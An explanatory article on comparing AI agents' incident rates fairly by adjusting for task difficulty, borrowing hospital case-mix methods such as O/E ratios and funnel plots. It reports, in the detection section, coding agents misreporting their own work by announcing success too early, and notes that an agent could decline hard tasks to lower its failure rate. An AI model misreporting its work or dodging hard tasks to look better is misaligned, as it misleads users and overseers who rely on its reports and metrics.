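# Adjusting AI agents' incident rates for the difficulty of their tasks

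## What is wrong with comparing agents by their raw failure counts?

An AI agent is a language model together with the software (the scaffold) that lets it use tools and take actions. People give agents whole jobs, such as fixing a bug, answering a customer's complaint or reconciling bank statements. An incident is a failure, harm or rule violation that counts against an agent under a definition its operator set in advance. The incident rate is the number of incidents divided by the number of tasks attempted, or by some other stated measure of exposure, such as hours of use.

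Anyone who runs, buys or regulates several agents will want to know which of them go wrong most, and the cheapest way to find out is to count. But several things besides the quality of the agent feed into a count. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, separate three of them for AI systems in general: how readily people report incidents, how widely a system is in use, and how often each use does harm. For a single agent this comes to

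recorded incidents = tasks attempted × incidents per task × share of incidents detected

A raw failure count depends on how many tasks an agent did, how often it failed, and how many of its failures were detected. Only the failure rate reflects how good the agent is, and it also depends on the agent's case mix, meaning the make-up of its work by kind and difficulty. A task's difficulty is how likely it is to go wrong for a stated reference group of agents or people. If the agent's own failures defined difficulty, adjusting for it would excuse every failure. So one agent can have a higher raw count than an equally good one because it did more tasks, did harder tasks, or had failures that were easier to detect.

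### No denominator

If a company sends an agent twice as many tasks and nothing else changes, it should expect twice as many incidents. Public counts of AI incidents often lack a denominator because outsiders seldom know how much a system is used, so researchers have to build one from the data they can find. For self-driving cars, *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) uses the autonomous miles in California's motor vehicle records, which measure exposure directly. For deepfakes, it makes a rough estimate of the installed base from the stars that users of the code-hosting site GitHub give to the main open-source tools.

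Dividing failures by even a rough measure of usage can reverse the apparent trend. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a report on insuring AI agents, an index of AI usage rises substantially faster than an index of incidents, so the incident rate falls even as the count grows. This evidence is thin, because there are only three annual data points and the incident index mixes near-misses with actual harms.

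The numerator of an incident rate also needs a fixed unit. Mengesha and colleagues searched a public database of AI incidents for chatbot conversations that encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two matching entries for 2024, with one case each, and 12 for 2025. Of those 12, six described individual people, three described safety tests, and three were composite accounts covering many users at once. The composite accounts brought the estimated number of cases for 2025 to between 10,014 and 110,025, so the number of entries rose sixfold while the estimated number of cases rose at least five-thousandfold.

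An operator with complete logs can avoid most of this by counting the tasks each agent attempted, but cannot tell from the logs which of those tasks went wrong without anyone noticing.

### Unequal detection

Many failure counts rely on user complaints, but users don't complain about most failures. For *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) had a language model annotate 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. It marked 62,557 as failures of some kind. Of these, 79% were invisible, meaning the user gave no overt sign that anything was wrong, and another 9% had mixed signs. A monitor that relied on complaints and corrections would therefore have caught only 12% of the failures. Many of the conversations were a single exchange, which left users little room to complain, but even in longer conversations 50% of failures were invisible. When Potts and Sudhof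 gave 2,000 of the old prompts to four newer models, the failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%, but most of the remaining failures were still invisible.

The most important finding for comparing agents is that failures are more visible in some kinds of work than in others. It comes from chats rather than agents at work, but it probably applies to agents too. Visible failures were most strongly associated with software development, where users can test the answer and tend to object when it is wrong. An agent that serves programmers may therefore get more complaints than one that serves novelists, even if both fail equally often.

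Raw failure counts can also miss failures that users don't report. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) extracted 16,118 episodes of misalignment from 20,574 real coding sessions, counting an episode only if the developer pushed back in the chat. This excluded cases where the developer silently discarded the output or repaired the code by hand. In 22.58% of the episodes, the agent had misreported its own work, for instance by announcing success too early. Such misreporting also suppresses complaints, because a user who believes the report has no reason to complain.

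Serious failures may also go unreported. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) asked 73 experienced users about 23 kinds of failure. The kinds that participants rated as more severe tended to be the ones they expected to be harder to notice (a rank correlation of −0.61 between severity and noticeability). How often each kind came up on Reddit was almost unrelated to how many participants had met it (0.03). Only 14 to 17 participants rated each kind, and they estimated how noticeable failures were without being tested on noticing them, so the exact figures deserve little weight. But if the pattern holds, complaint counts are least reliable for the severe failures that operators most need to know about.

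Automated monitoring can catch failures that people don't report. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that the monitor for its internal coding agents had caught everything employees reported, and more. Across tens of millions of runs, it raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, or at most one per ten thousand runs. Many of these came from deliberate testing, and counting them would blame the agents for incidents that people had set out to provoke. Comparing the alerts with employees' reports is also a limited check on the monitor, because it can't reveal failures that both missed. If one company monitors its agents this way and another waits for complaints, the difference between their failure counts will largely reflect how they detect failures.

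### Unequal difficulty

Suppose two agents have each attempted 1,000 tasks, and a reviewer has checked every result against the same definition of failure.

| Tasks | A: attempted | A: failures | A: rate | B: attempted | B: failures | B: rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 900 | 27 | 3% | 200 | 4 | 2% |
| Hard | 100 | 20 | 20% | 800 | 120 | 15% |
| All | 1,000 | 47 | 4.7% | 1,000 | 124 | 12.4% |

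Agent B fails less often than A on easy tasks and less often than A on hard tasks. Overall it fails 2.6 times as often. (Treat the percentages as the agents' true long-run rates. With real counts this small, chance alone could produce the gaps between A and B within each row.)

Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox, after Edward Simpson, who described it in 1951. A difference that holds within every group can reverse in the pooled data. In a well-known medical example, one treatment for kidney stones had a higher success rate than another for small stones (93% against 87%) and for large ones (73% against 69%), but a lower rate overall (78% against 83%), because doctors tended to use it on the large stones.

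The reversal comes from the weights. An agent's overall rate is the average of its rates on easy and hard tasks, each weighted by its share of the agent's work:

A: 0.9 × 3% + 0.1 × 20% = 4.7%

B: 0.2 × 2% + 0.8 × 15% = 12.4%

An agent's overall failure rate depends on the mix of easy and hard tasks it was given, as well as on how often it fails at each kind. For the same reason, hospitals compare their deaths with the number expected among equally ill patients and report the ratio of observed to expected deaths, or O/E ratio. The ranking can flip only if the agents' task mixes differ and the gap between easy and hard work is large relative to the gap between the agents. Here, going from easy to hard tasks adds 17 percentage points to A's failure rate and 13 to B's, whereas switching agents changes the rate by only 1 point on easy tasks and 5 on hard ones. A smaller difference in mix than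 the table shows would still flip the ranking. If A's work stays the same, B starts to look worse once hard tasks make up about 21% of its work.

Data on coding agents show a reversal of this kind, though for run length rather than failure rate. Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026), in *Beyond Resolution Rates*, analysed 9,374 runs by 19 agents on the same 500 bug-fixing tasks. Every agent's failed runs were longer than its successful ones, by 14% to 112%, which makes long runs look like a sign of trouble. But when they compared runs on the same task, using the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others did not, the successful runs were longer, averaging 44.0 steps against 39.6. The original pattern arose because hard tasks take more steps and agents fail them more often. Mehtiyev and Assunção acknowledge that the second comparison holds the task fixed but not the agent, so the successful runs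 may be longer simply because stronger agents take more steps.

Their result also shows why one can't split the data by just any variable. Splitting A's and B's tasks by difficulty is right because the difficulty was fixed before either agent started. If "hard" had meant "took more than fifty steps", an easy task on which an agent wasted enough steps would have counted as hard and improved that agent's record on hard tasks.

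The chance of detecting a failure can also depend on the task's difficulty. Suppose the reviewer catches every failure on easy tasks but only one in four on hard tasks, where checking takes an expert. The log would then contain 32 failures for A (27 + 5) and 34 for B (4 + 30), and the agents would look about equally good. An analyst who then adjusted for difficulty would be using hard-task failure rates of 5% for A and 3.75% for B, a quarter of the true rates.

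### Monitoring by averages

*Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (Boston, Hanson and colleagues, June 2026) reports that the dominant practice is to track mean accuracy, composite scores or error rates over time, and to raise an alert when one of them crosses a threshold. The paper accepts that this works for narrow tasks with similar inputs and clear right answers. An auditing agent's work has neither, since it may do a simple bank reconciliation in one session and a complex analysis of many documents in the next. The paper gives the example of a system with 87% mean accuracy that is reliable on routine work but fails unpredictably on the complex cases that carry the most risk. A system would average 87%, for instance, if it got 95% right on the routine nine-tenths of its work and 15% right on the rest.

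The argument is sound, but their experiment does not test it. They ran an early-stage auditing system with known defects 220 times on synthetic documents, and those defects made runs with planted errors look the same as runs without them. The experiment does show that alert counts can mislead. Of 243 findings in the second-highest severity class, 220 came from a single monitor that fired once in every run because stray system files had doubled the number of documents it expected.

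*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) raises another objection to averages, which is that a mean success rate does not distinguish a harmless formatting error from the deletion of a user's files. This problem would remain even if every agent did the same tasks.

Even when agents do the same tasks, no single ranking suits every purpose. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) tested 16 systems on the same business tasks, which its makers had labelled easy, medium or hard. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol tied overall at 81.26%, but on the hard tasks Sonnet 5 came second with 79.05% and GPT-5.6 Sol ninth with 74.32%. The tie depends on the benchmark's mix of tasks, so a buyer with mostly hard work should not treat the two as equals.

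### Decisions that go wrong

Suppose the firm that runs A and B looks only at the bottom row of the table and, to reduce failures, withdraws B and gives its work to A. At A's rates, A would have 6 failures on the 200 easy tasks and 160 on the 800 hard ones, a total of 166 on work where B had 124.

A raw failure count can also miss a decline in performance. Suppose an update makes A worse at both kinds of task, so that it fails on 4% of easy tasks and 24% of hard ones, but the firm also sends it less hard work, with 975 easy tasks and 25 hard ones. A then fails 39 + 6 = 45 times in 1,000, and its overall failure rate falls from 4.7% to 4.5%. An alert set at 5% would not trigger. The opposite error is also possible. In *Comparing AI Coding Agents*, Pinna, Gong and colleagues (2026) found that project maintainers accepted a growing share of the code changes submitted by the coding agent Devin,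 even as its work shifted towards new features, which maintainers accept less often than documentation (66.1% against 82.1%). The raw trend may therefore understate how much Devin improved.

Comparing raw counts also favors agents that take easier work. If A's developer has it decline all 100 of its hard tasks, its failure rate drops from 4.7% to 3%. To reach 3% on the original 1,000 tasks, the developer would have to eliminate 17 of A's 47 failures, which takes engineering. If a firm pays or promotes agents by raw failure rate, declining hard tasks is a much easier way to improve the rate, and those tasks go to whichever agent cannot refuse them.

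## How much do agents' assignments differ, and how much does that matter?

Agent A looked better than B in the totals only because B had most of the hard work. Whether real comparisons go wrong in the same way depends on how much the difficulty of agents' assignments differs, and on how much of the variation in failure comes from the task rather than the agent. AI companies' usage records provide evidence about how assignments differ. The best evidence about the source of the variation in failure comes from benchmarks in which the same agent attempts the same task several times.

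### Users choose what to delegate

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, gives models a fixed collection of tasks and estimates how long a task, in human working time, each model can complete half the time. Its estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was about 2 hours. In *New building blocks for understanding AI use*, a report in its Economic Index series, Anthropic (2026) estimated the same 50% point in real use from a million conversations on Claude.ai, its consumer product, and a million transcripts from its API, which mostly serves businesses. The data came from November 2025, when most conversations used Sonnet 4.5. Claude succeeded half the time at tasks of about 3.5 hours on the API and about 19 hours on Claude.ai.

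Anthropic gives two reasons for the gap. Users bring Claude tasks they are fairly confident will work, and they split complex jobs into smaller steps, which gives Claude a chance to correct course. The choice of tasks is a difference in case mix, which risk adjustment can in principle remove. Correction along the way is a form of help. If a user catches a mistake at the third step, the failure may never be recorded, so two agents with identical tasks will have different failure rates if one has more attentive users, and no measure of task difficulty would explain the difference.

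The 19-hour figure is uncertain. Claude itself judged whether each conversation succeeded and estimated how long a person would have needed. The 50% point comes from a straight line fitted to averages for types of task, and because the line is shallow, a small change in its slope would move that point a long way. The figures for Claude.ai and the API differ more than fivefold. That gap is better evidence than the gap between either and METR, because the same company measured Claude.ai and the API in the same way, on mostly the same model.

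Selection also makes difficulty look less important than it is. In the same data, Claude succeeded at 66% of tasks that call for a college degree and 70% of tasks that call for less than a high school education. One reason for the small gap may be that years of schooling are a poor measure of difficulty for a language model. Another is probably that people stop asking Claude for the kinds of hard tasks they have seen it fail at, so the hard tasks left in the data are ones it can do. An analyst who relied on such data would underestimate the effect of difficulty, and would then adjust too little for it when assessing an agent that cannot turn down hard tasks.

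Agents sometimes do worse in real use than on benchmarks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the length of task that agents inside OpenAI and Google complete 80% of the time with METR-style estimates for models of the same strength. The internal figures were 33 and 41 times shorter. These multiples are rough because the METR-style estimates are extrapolated from scores on a different index. Still, it is plausible that agents succeed less often for researchers who hand over messy, unfinished problems than for consumers who ask for what they expect to get.

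### The choice of model and the experience of the user

When a company offers several models, its customers partly decide which tasks each model gets. In *Learning curves*, Anthropic (2026) studied a week of use in February 2026 and found that people choose Opus, its most capable class of model, more often for better-paid kinds of work. On Claude.ai, 34% of software developers' tasks involved Opus, against 12% of tutors' tasks. Opus's share rose by 1.5 percentage points on Claude.ai and by 2.8 on the API for each extra $10 in the hourly wage of the people who normally do a task.

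If better-paid work is also harder for a model, Opus's raw failure rate will make it look worse than it should against cheaper models, as happened to B. Wages are only a rough guide to difficulty, though. A $40 difference in hourly wage shifts Opus's share by 6 percentage points on Claude.ai and 11 on the API, so the models' assignments differ much less than A's and B's did.

Who the users are also matters. Anthropic compared people who had signed up at least six months earlier with everyone else and found that the longer-standing users' conversations succeeded about 5 percentage points more often. The gap was about 3 points within the same narrowly defined type of task, and about 4 after also allowing for the model, purpose and country. So the choice of tasks explains part of the advantage but not most of it. The rest may be because people gain skill with practice, because early adopters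 were different from the start, or because people who got poor results have left. In any of these cases, an agent with experienced users will have a lower failure rate for reasons unrelated to the agent.

The first adjustment, for differences in tasks, narrowed long-standing users' lead over newcomers. This is a little surprising, because long-standing users' tasks sound harder. They are over-represented in requests about AI research, managing code versions and raising money for startups, while newcomers ask for haikus, sports scores and party food. The narrower lead implies that long-standing users' tasks were on balance ones at which Claude succeeds more often (or at which Claude, as the judge, is more likely to see success). Operators therefore can't rank tasks by difficulty just by how demanding they sound.

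An agent's mix of tasks can also shift without anyone deciding to change it. Between November 2025 and February 2026, coursework fell from 19% to 12% of conversations on Claude.ai and personal use rose from 35% to 42%, partly because students in some countries were on winter break.

### A rising success rate at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes how the company's own researchers use coding agents, and its figures show the work and the success rate changing together. The researchers increasingly delegate longer and higher-level tasks. Code for research and infrastructure dominated in January, but technical help and the monitoring of training runs had grown notably by August. Customers are also delegating longer tasks. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of individual users who gave OpenAI's Codex agent at least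 one task that would take a person more than eight hours had risen nearly tenfold since the start of the year.

Success rates should fall as tasks get longer, so OpenAI grouped tasks by the time a person would need, and found that success generally rose from January to July in several of the groups. It left out sessions whose outcome its automated classifier couldn't determine, which would bias the result if failures at hard tasks are the hardest to recognise. People also helped the agents, intervening at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months.

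In November OpenAI followed this with a second *Research acceleration* report (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the report's estimates of how often agents succeeded without human intervention. From March to October, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a human two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight. Success rates varied even more by the kind of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded at an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems and 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users.

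Part of the rise may have come from researchers choosing different tasks. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they assign, so the figures don't isolate changes in capability. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) lists stronger models and better choices about what to delegate as possible causes.

Some arithmetic gives an idea of the scale. Suppose the agents never improved, and all of the work was either monitoring, at 79% success, or serving code, at 25%. Moving a tenth of the work from serving code to monitoring would then raise overall success by 5.4 points:

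0.10 × (79% − 25%) = 5.4 points

Researchers would have had to move about 43% of all the work to get the full 23-point rise this way. This is only a rough check, because the two rates aren't specific to two-to-four-hour tasks. Monitoring did grow over the year, so some of the improvement probably comes from the change in mix, but only a very large shift would explain all of it. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing success rates for each kind of work in both months, letting readers apply October's rates to March's mix.

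Human time seems to be an incomplete measure of difficulty. In the same figures, October's success rate was 11 points lower on four-to-eight-hour tasks than on two-to-four-hour ones, but it differed by 54 points between monitoring and serving code. Differences in task length may account for part of the 54 points. Still, a firm that adjusted only for human time would treat a three-hour monitoring job and a three-hour serving job as equally risky, when their risks very likely differ.

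### How much of the variation in failure lies in the task?

Several research groups have built programs that watch an agent at work and predict whether it will fail. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) at North Carolina State University suspected that these programs mostly recognise hard tasks rather than runs that are going badly. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, their study, is the most direct evidence on how much failure depends on the task.

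Such predictors are usually scored by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that the predictor gives a randomly chosen failed run a higher risk than a randomly chosen successful one, with ties counting as half. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Published failure predictors often reach 0.85 to 0.94.

The study opens with two bug-fixing tasks from Django, a framework for building websites. One agent attempted each task ten times, solving the first nine times and the second only once. Now take a predictor that never looks at a run. It gives every attempt at the first task a risk of 0.1 and every attempt at the second a risk of 0.9. The 20 runs contain ten failures and ten successes, which makes 100 pairs:

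- 81 pairs match a failure on the hard task with a success on the easy one, and the predictor ranks these correctly.
- 1 pair matches the failure on the easy task with the success on the hard one, and the predictor gets it wrong.
- 18 pairs come from within one task, and the predictor gives both runs the same score.

AUROC = (81 + 18 × ½) / 100 = 0.90

A predictor with no information about any individual run scores as well as the published predictors. Within either task, it scores exactly 0.5 because every pair is a tie.

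The same split works for any collection of runs:

pooled AUROC = w × (AUROC within tasks) + (1 − w) × (AUROC across tasks)

w is the share of pairs in which both runs come from the same model on the same task. It is 0.18 in the Django example, but it shrinks as the number of tasks grows. In the large collections that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues analysed, w was below 0.0007, so more than 99.93% of the comparisons were between runs that differed in task, model or both. The pooled score contained almost no information about why one of a model's attempts at a task fails when another succeeds.

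On 80,036 coding runs by three Llama-3 models, a predictor that used only a model's failure rate on its other attempts at the same task scored 0.945 when all runs were pooled and 0.5 within tasks. The 0.945 partly reflects differences between models, because the failure rates were specific to each model. In a second collection of 67,074 runs, all by one model, only the task could differ, and the same kind of predictor scored 0.974.

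Before the agent had done anything, one released monitor, EarlyEval, scored up to 0.72 with all tasks pooled, but exactly 0.5 within tasks. The monitors in the study generally scored between 0.50 and 0.55 within tasks early in a run, though they improved later. An operator who counted such early alarms as incidents would mostly be counting hard tasks, and an agent like B would set off more of them than A no matter how well it worked.

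### Task against model

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues used a third collection, of 6,834 runs by 17 models on 134 tasks, to separate the effect of the task from that of the model. Each model attempted each task three times, so unequal assignments can't distort the comparison. A predictor given only the task's subject area and the difficulty tier assigned by the benchmark's makers scored 0.826, while one given only the model's identity scored 0.568. Adding the model's identity to the task information raised the score only to 0.845.

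Agents can differ substantially even when the AUROC is near 0.5, so the choice of agent can still matter, as A and B show. The middle column below uses the tasks they actually received. The last column shows the results if each had received 500 easy tasks and 500 hard ones, with its failure rate on each kind unchanged.

| What the predictor knows | AUROC, actual tasks | AUROC, equal mix |
|---|---|---|
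| Whether the task is hard | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Which agent is doing it | 0.62 (B riskier) | 0.54 (A riskier) |

If A and B had an equal mix of tasks, knowing the agent would give a score of only 0.54. Yet A would fail 115 times and B 85, and any buyer would care about 35% more failures. With their actual tasks, the score rises to 0.62, but only because the agent's name indicates how difficult the work is, and B wrongly looks more likely to fail than A.

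The gap between 0.826 and 0.568 also depends on which tasks and models were in the collection. Failure rates varied widely across its three difficulty tiers, at 31%, 71% and 96%. If the tasks had been more alike, or the 17 models had differed more in ability, the task would have predicted less and the model more. All the models also ran in the same scaffold, so the 0.568 doesn't reflect differences between scaffolds. A firm choosing between two agents for fairly uniform work shouldn't assume that the task matters that much more than the agent.

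Tasks that are hard for one model tend to be hard for another. When two models each attempted the same 500 coding tasks ten times, their success rates on individual tasks had a correlation of 0.86. It is therefore reasonable to define difficulty by a reference group's results. But one model's results don't always carry over to another. In a simulation where a system had to decide which tasks to spend a limited budget on, it solved 46 tasks when it used the Llama models' record to choose tasks for a different model in a different scaffold, and 53 when it started with no record.

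Chance accounts for much of the remaining variation. In the 17-model collection, about 70% of the variance in outcomes came from differences between combinations of model and task, and about 30% came from differences among repeated attempts by the same model at the same task. In 22% of the combinations, the three attempts did not all have the same outcome. Even an operator who knew every task's difficulty exactly would need many tasks per agent before a difference in failures was good evidence of a difference between the agents.

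Assignments will probably stay uneven, because sorting tasks by difficulty saves money. In a similar simulation with the two models whose records did agree, one model solved about 167 tasks on a tight budget when tasks were ranked by the other's success rate and the expected cost, compared with 53 when it took them in rotation. A firm that sorts its work this way and sends the leftovers to a second agent will create the same kind of imbalance that made B look worse than A.

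## How do hospitals adjust death rates for how ill their patients are?

Ambulance crews and family doctors send many of the most serious cases to the hospitals best equipped to treat them, so a good hospital can have a high death rate for the same reason that agent B had a high failure rate. Health services adjust for this using the O/E ratio. England publishes one every month for each of the trusts that run its general hospitals. Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older people, publishes a similar figure for American hospitals.

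### From patients' records to an O/E ratio

The analyst first chooses facts about each patient that were true at admission, such as age, diagnosis, other illnesses and whether the admission was an emergency. The analyst leaves out later events, such as a transfer to intensive care, because the hospital's own mistakes may have caused them, just as an agent's own mistakes may have increased its step count.

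Next, the analyst fits a logistic regression to the records of patients from all the hospitals. This is an equation that turns the facts about a patient into a probability of death, p:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

The x's are facts about the patient, coded as numbers, and fitting the equation finds the b's that best match who lived and who died. The log-odds on the left-hand side can take any value, while p always stays between 0 and 1. The equation leaves out which hospital treated the patient, so p is the patient's risk at an average hospital.

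A hospital's expected deaths, E, are the sum of p over all its patients. The O/E ratio is its observed deaths, O, divided by E.

Suppose the fitted equation for some illness starts at −4 and adds 1.0 for an emergency admission, 1.2 for a patient aged 75 or over, and 0.5 for each other serious illness. A hospital with 500 such patients might then have these expected deaths:

| Patients | Number | Log-odds | Risk of death | Expected deaths |
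|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned, under 75, no other illness | 200 | −4.0 | 1.8% | 3.6 |
| Emergency, under 75, no other illness | 200 | −3.0 | 4.7% | 9.5 |
| Emergency, 75 or over, no other illness | 80 | −1.8 | 14.2% | 11.3 |
| Emergency, 75 or over, two other illnesses | 20 | −0.8 | 31.0% | 6.2 |
| All | 500 | | | 30.6 |

If 36 of the patients died, the O/E ratio is 36 / 30.6 = 1.18, or 18% more deaths than an average hospital would have had. The hospital's raw death rate is 7.2%. If a second hospital admitted 500 patients of the lowest-risk kind and 12 died, its raw death rate would be only 2.4%, but its O/E ratio would be worse, at 12 / 9.0 = 1.33.

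These equations separate high-risk from low-risk patients better for some illnesses than for others. An early version of the English models had an average AUROC of 0.83 across diagnosis groups, but the groups ranged from 0.53, barely better than guessing, to 0.97. Where the AUROC is close to 0.5, either the patients all have similar risks or the model lacks the information to tell them apart, and adjustment changes little.

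### Average death rates or an average case mix

The O/E ratio is a form of indirect standardisation, which applies the average hospital's death rates to each hospital's own patients. Direct standardisation applies each hospital's own death rates to one common case mix. Suppose hospital h has n_hs patients in group s and a death rate of p_hs among them. Let p_s be the average hospital's death rate for that group, and w_s the group's share of the common case mix. Then

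indirect: O/E = Σ n_hs p_hs / Σ n_hs p_s

direct: standardised death rate = Σ w_s p_hs

Direct standardisation is the more natural comparison because it shows how many people would die at each hospital if they all treated the same patients. We used it earlier to work out that A would fail 166 times on the tasks where B failed 124 times, with B's tasks as the common mix.

But direct standardisation requires a death rate for every group at every hospital, and some hospitals have no patients in some groups. Nicholl, Jacques and Campbell (2013), in *Direct risk standardisation*, give an example with two hospitals, only one of which admits children. The hospital without children has death rates of 12% for adults and 24% for elderly people, while the other has 10% and 20%, plus 20% for children. If a quarter of the country's patients are children, half are adults and a quarter are elderly, the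 standardised rates are

with children: 0.25 × 20% + 0.5 × 10% + 0.25 × 20% = 15%

without children: 0.5 × 12% + 0.25 × 24% = 12%

One hospital is 20% worse than the other for every patient both would admit, but it now looks 20% better. Rescaling its weights to add up to 1 raises its rate to 16%, but it still looks only 7% worse.

Such gaps are normal. Nicholl and colleagues used an English model that divides patients into more than 5,000 combinations of characteristics, and each of the 146 hospitals they studied had no patients in some of them. The combinations a hospital did cover often made up less than 80% of the national case mix. Because of these gaps, health services generally use the O/E ratio.

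### Why two hospitals' ratios aren't comparable

The formula for the O/E ratio can be rearranged to show what the ratio averages:

O/E = Σ (share of the hospital's expected deaths in group s) × (p_hs / p_s)

If a hospital's death rate is 10% above average in every patient group, its ratio is 1.10 whatever its case mix. But if a hospital does better with some groups than with others, its ratio also depends on how many patients it has in each.

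*Hospital Standardized Mortality Ratio* (Pouw, Peelen and colleagues, 2013) describes two imaginary hospitals. In each, 3% of urgent patients and 4% of non-urgent patients die, compared with national rates of 6% and 2%. One hospital admits 1,000 urgent patients and 4,000 non-urgent ones, and the other admits 4,000 urgent patients and 1,000 non-urgent ones.

Mostly non-urgent: O/E = (30 + 160) / (60 + 80) = 1.36

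Mostly urgent: O/E = (120 + 40) / (240 + 20) = 0.62

A given patient faces the same risk at either hospital, so direct standardisation gives both hospitals the same score. Their O/E ratios differ because both hospitals do well with urgent patients and badly with the rest, and one has four times as many urgent patients as the other.

The problem arises even when urgent patients die more often than non-urgent ones, as one would expect. Nicholl and colleagues describe two hospitals that each have death rates of 80% for high-risk patients and 20% for low-risk ones, compared with 90% and 10% nationally. The ratio of actual to expected deaths is 1.05 for the hospital with 40% high-risk patients and 1.12 for the one with 30%.

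The ratio can even rank a better hospital behind a worse one. Roessler, Schmitt and Schoffer (2021), in *Can we trust the standardized mortality ratio?*, set out five requirements for a fair measure and used algebra to check whether the O/E ratio meets them:

- It should rise whenever a hospital's death rate rises for any group it treats.
- It should not depend on case mix.
- It should not depend on the hospital's size.
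- It should give equal scores to hospitals that perform equally in every group.
- It should never favour a hospital that is worse for some group and better for none.

One of their examples shows how the ratio fails the last requirement. Hospital X has five patients in each of two groups, with death rates of 10% and 20%. Hospital Y has five patients in the first group and 15 in the second, with death rates of 10% and 15%. Y does as well as X in the first group and better in the second. But if the expected rates are 20% and 10%, X's ratio is 1.5 / 1.5 = 1.00 and Y's is 2.75 / 2.5 = 1.10. Both hospitals have half the expected death rate in the first group, but this helps X more because that group makes up a larger share of its patients.

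The ratio meets only the requirements about rising death rates and size when the expected rates come from hospitals outside the comparison, and none of the five when they come from the hospitals being compared. In the second case, each hospital helps set its own benchmark. In an extreme example, one hospital treats all 100 patients of a certain kind, along with 50 others. With the numbers Roessler and colleagues chose, raising the death rate among the 100 from 10% to 100% would lower the hospital's O/E ratio from 1.29 to 1.06, because its expected deaths would rise by as much as its observed deaths.

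Roessler and colleagues used invented hospitals, so their proofs show what can happen but not how often it does. England calculates its expected death rates from the trusts it is assessing, so each trust's results affect the rates it is judged against. This effect is usually small because there are 118 trusts and the average one supplies less than 1% of the data. It would be much larger for a company that compared three agents with one another.

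### How much it matters in practice

Pouw and colleagues tested how large the distortion was in 61 Dutch hospitals. They fitted models for 50 diagnosis groups to about 4 million admissions from 2003 to 2009. In 2009, the hospitals' O/E ratios ranged from 0.68 to 1.32, and their share of urgent admissions ranged from 38% to 76%. The effect of urgency on the risk of death differed significantly between hospitals in 19 of the 50 groups, which is the condition that makes the ratios misleading. The effect of patients' other illnesses differed significantly in seven groups. Chance alone would produce two or three significant differences in 50 tests, so the evidence is much stronger for urgency than for other illnesses.

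They then recalculated each hospital's ratio as though it had the average Dutch share of urgent patients, keeping its death rates for urgent and non-urgent patients the same. The ratios changed by between −2.6% and +5.5%, and no hospital moved into or out of the "better than expected" or "worse than expected" category. Giving every hospital the average mix of other illnesses had a larger effect. Eight hospitals changed category, and one hospital's ratio rose from 0.95 to 1.23, moving it from 23rd place to 57th. Some of that jump may be noise, since a hospital's death rate among its few sickest patients can depend on only a few deaths.

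Comparisons become less reliable as case mixes differ more. Pouw and colleagues found that 35 of the 61 hospitals would have changed category if they had had some other hospital's mix of other illnesses, although 13 of the 35 were already close to a boundary. The researchers changed only one characteristic at a time, so the full distortion could be larger. On this evidence, O/E ratios are a fair guide when providers do broadly similar work, as most general hospitals do. Agents A and B, with 10% and 80% hard tasks, differ more in difficulty than any two of the Dutch hospitals did in urgency.

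Nicholl and colleagues proposed a fix that uses the same logistic model to estimate each patient's risk, but then sorts patients into about ten risk bands, each with roughly the same number of deaths nationally. They calculate each hospital's death rate in each band and average those rates, weighting each by the band's share of patients nationally. Direct standardisation is possible because almost every hospital has patients in every band.

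On about 6 million admissions to the 146 English hospitals, the new method gave almost the same results as the O/E ratio. Ordinary direct standardisation, with its many empty groups, gave different results, and two of the eight hospitals it rated worst were not among the worst 40 under the new method. In a second dataset, of 18,668 emergency admissions to nine centres, the new method and the O/E ratio never differed by more than 0.03. Nicholl and colleagues say they don't know how much patients must differ between hospitals before the choice between these two methods matters, and they think the choice of risk model is probably more important.

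Their fix is also incomplete, because patients with the same national risk of death can have different risks at a particular hospital. Suppose stroke patients and heart patients in one band both have a 10% risk nationally, but at each of two hospitals 5% of the stroke patients and 15% of the heart patients die. The hospital with the larger share of heart patients will score worse, even though the two hospitals have the same death rate for each group.

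### Chance and funnel plots

Even at an average hospital, the number of deaths varies by chance, typically by about √E, where E is the expected number of deaths. The O/E ratio therefore varies by about 1/√E, which is 32% for a hospital with 10 expected deaths and 2% for one with 2,400, about the average for an English trust. As a result, small hospitals tend to appear at both the top and bottom of a league table of raw ratios.

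A funnel plot allows for this. It shows each hospital as a dot, with expected deaths (E) on the horizontal axis and the O/E ratio on the vertical axis, and adds control limits that contain 95% of average hospitals. If chance is the only source of variation, the limits are roughly exp(±1.96 / √E), so they narrow into a funnel shape as expected deaths increase.

Real ratios vary more than this, partly because no model captures every difference between patients. The English method adds a term for the extra variation. In HSCIC's *Indicator Specification* (2015), published by the body that then ran the English indicator, the limits are

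exp(±1.96 × √(1/E + τ²))

where τ measures how much trusts' ratios vary beyond chance. HSCIC left out the highest and lowest 10% of trusts when estimating it, so that a few extreme ones could not widen the limits for everyone. The last column below uses τ = 0.05 as an illustration.

| Expected deaths | Limits for chance alone | Limits with τ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.54 to 1.86 | 0.53 to 1.87 |
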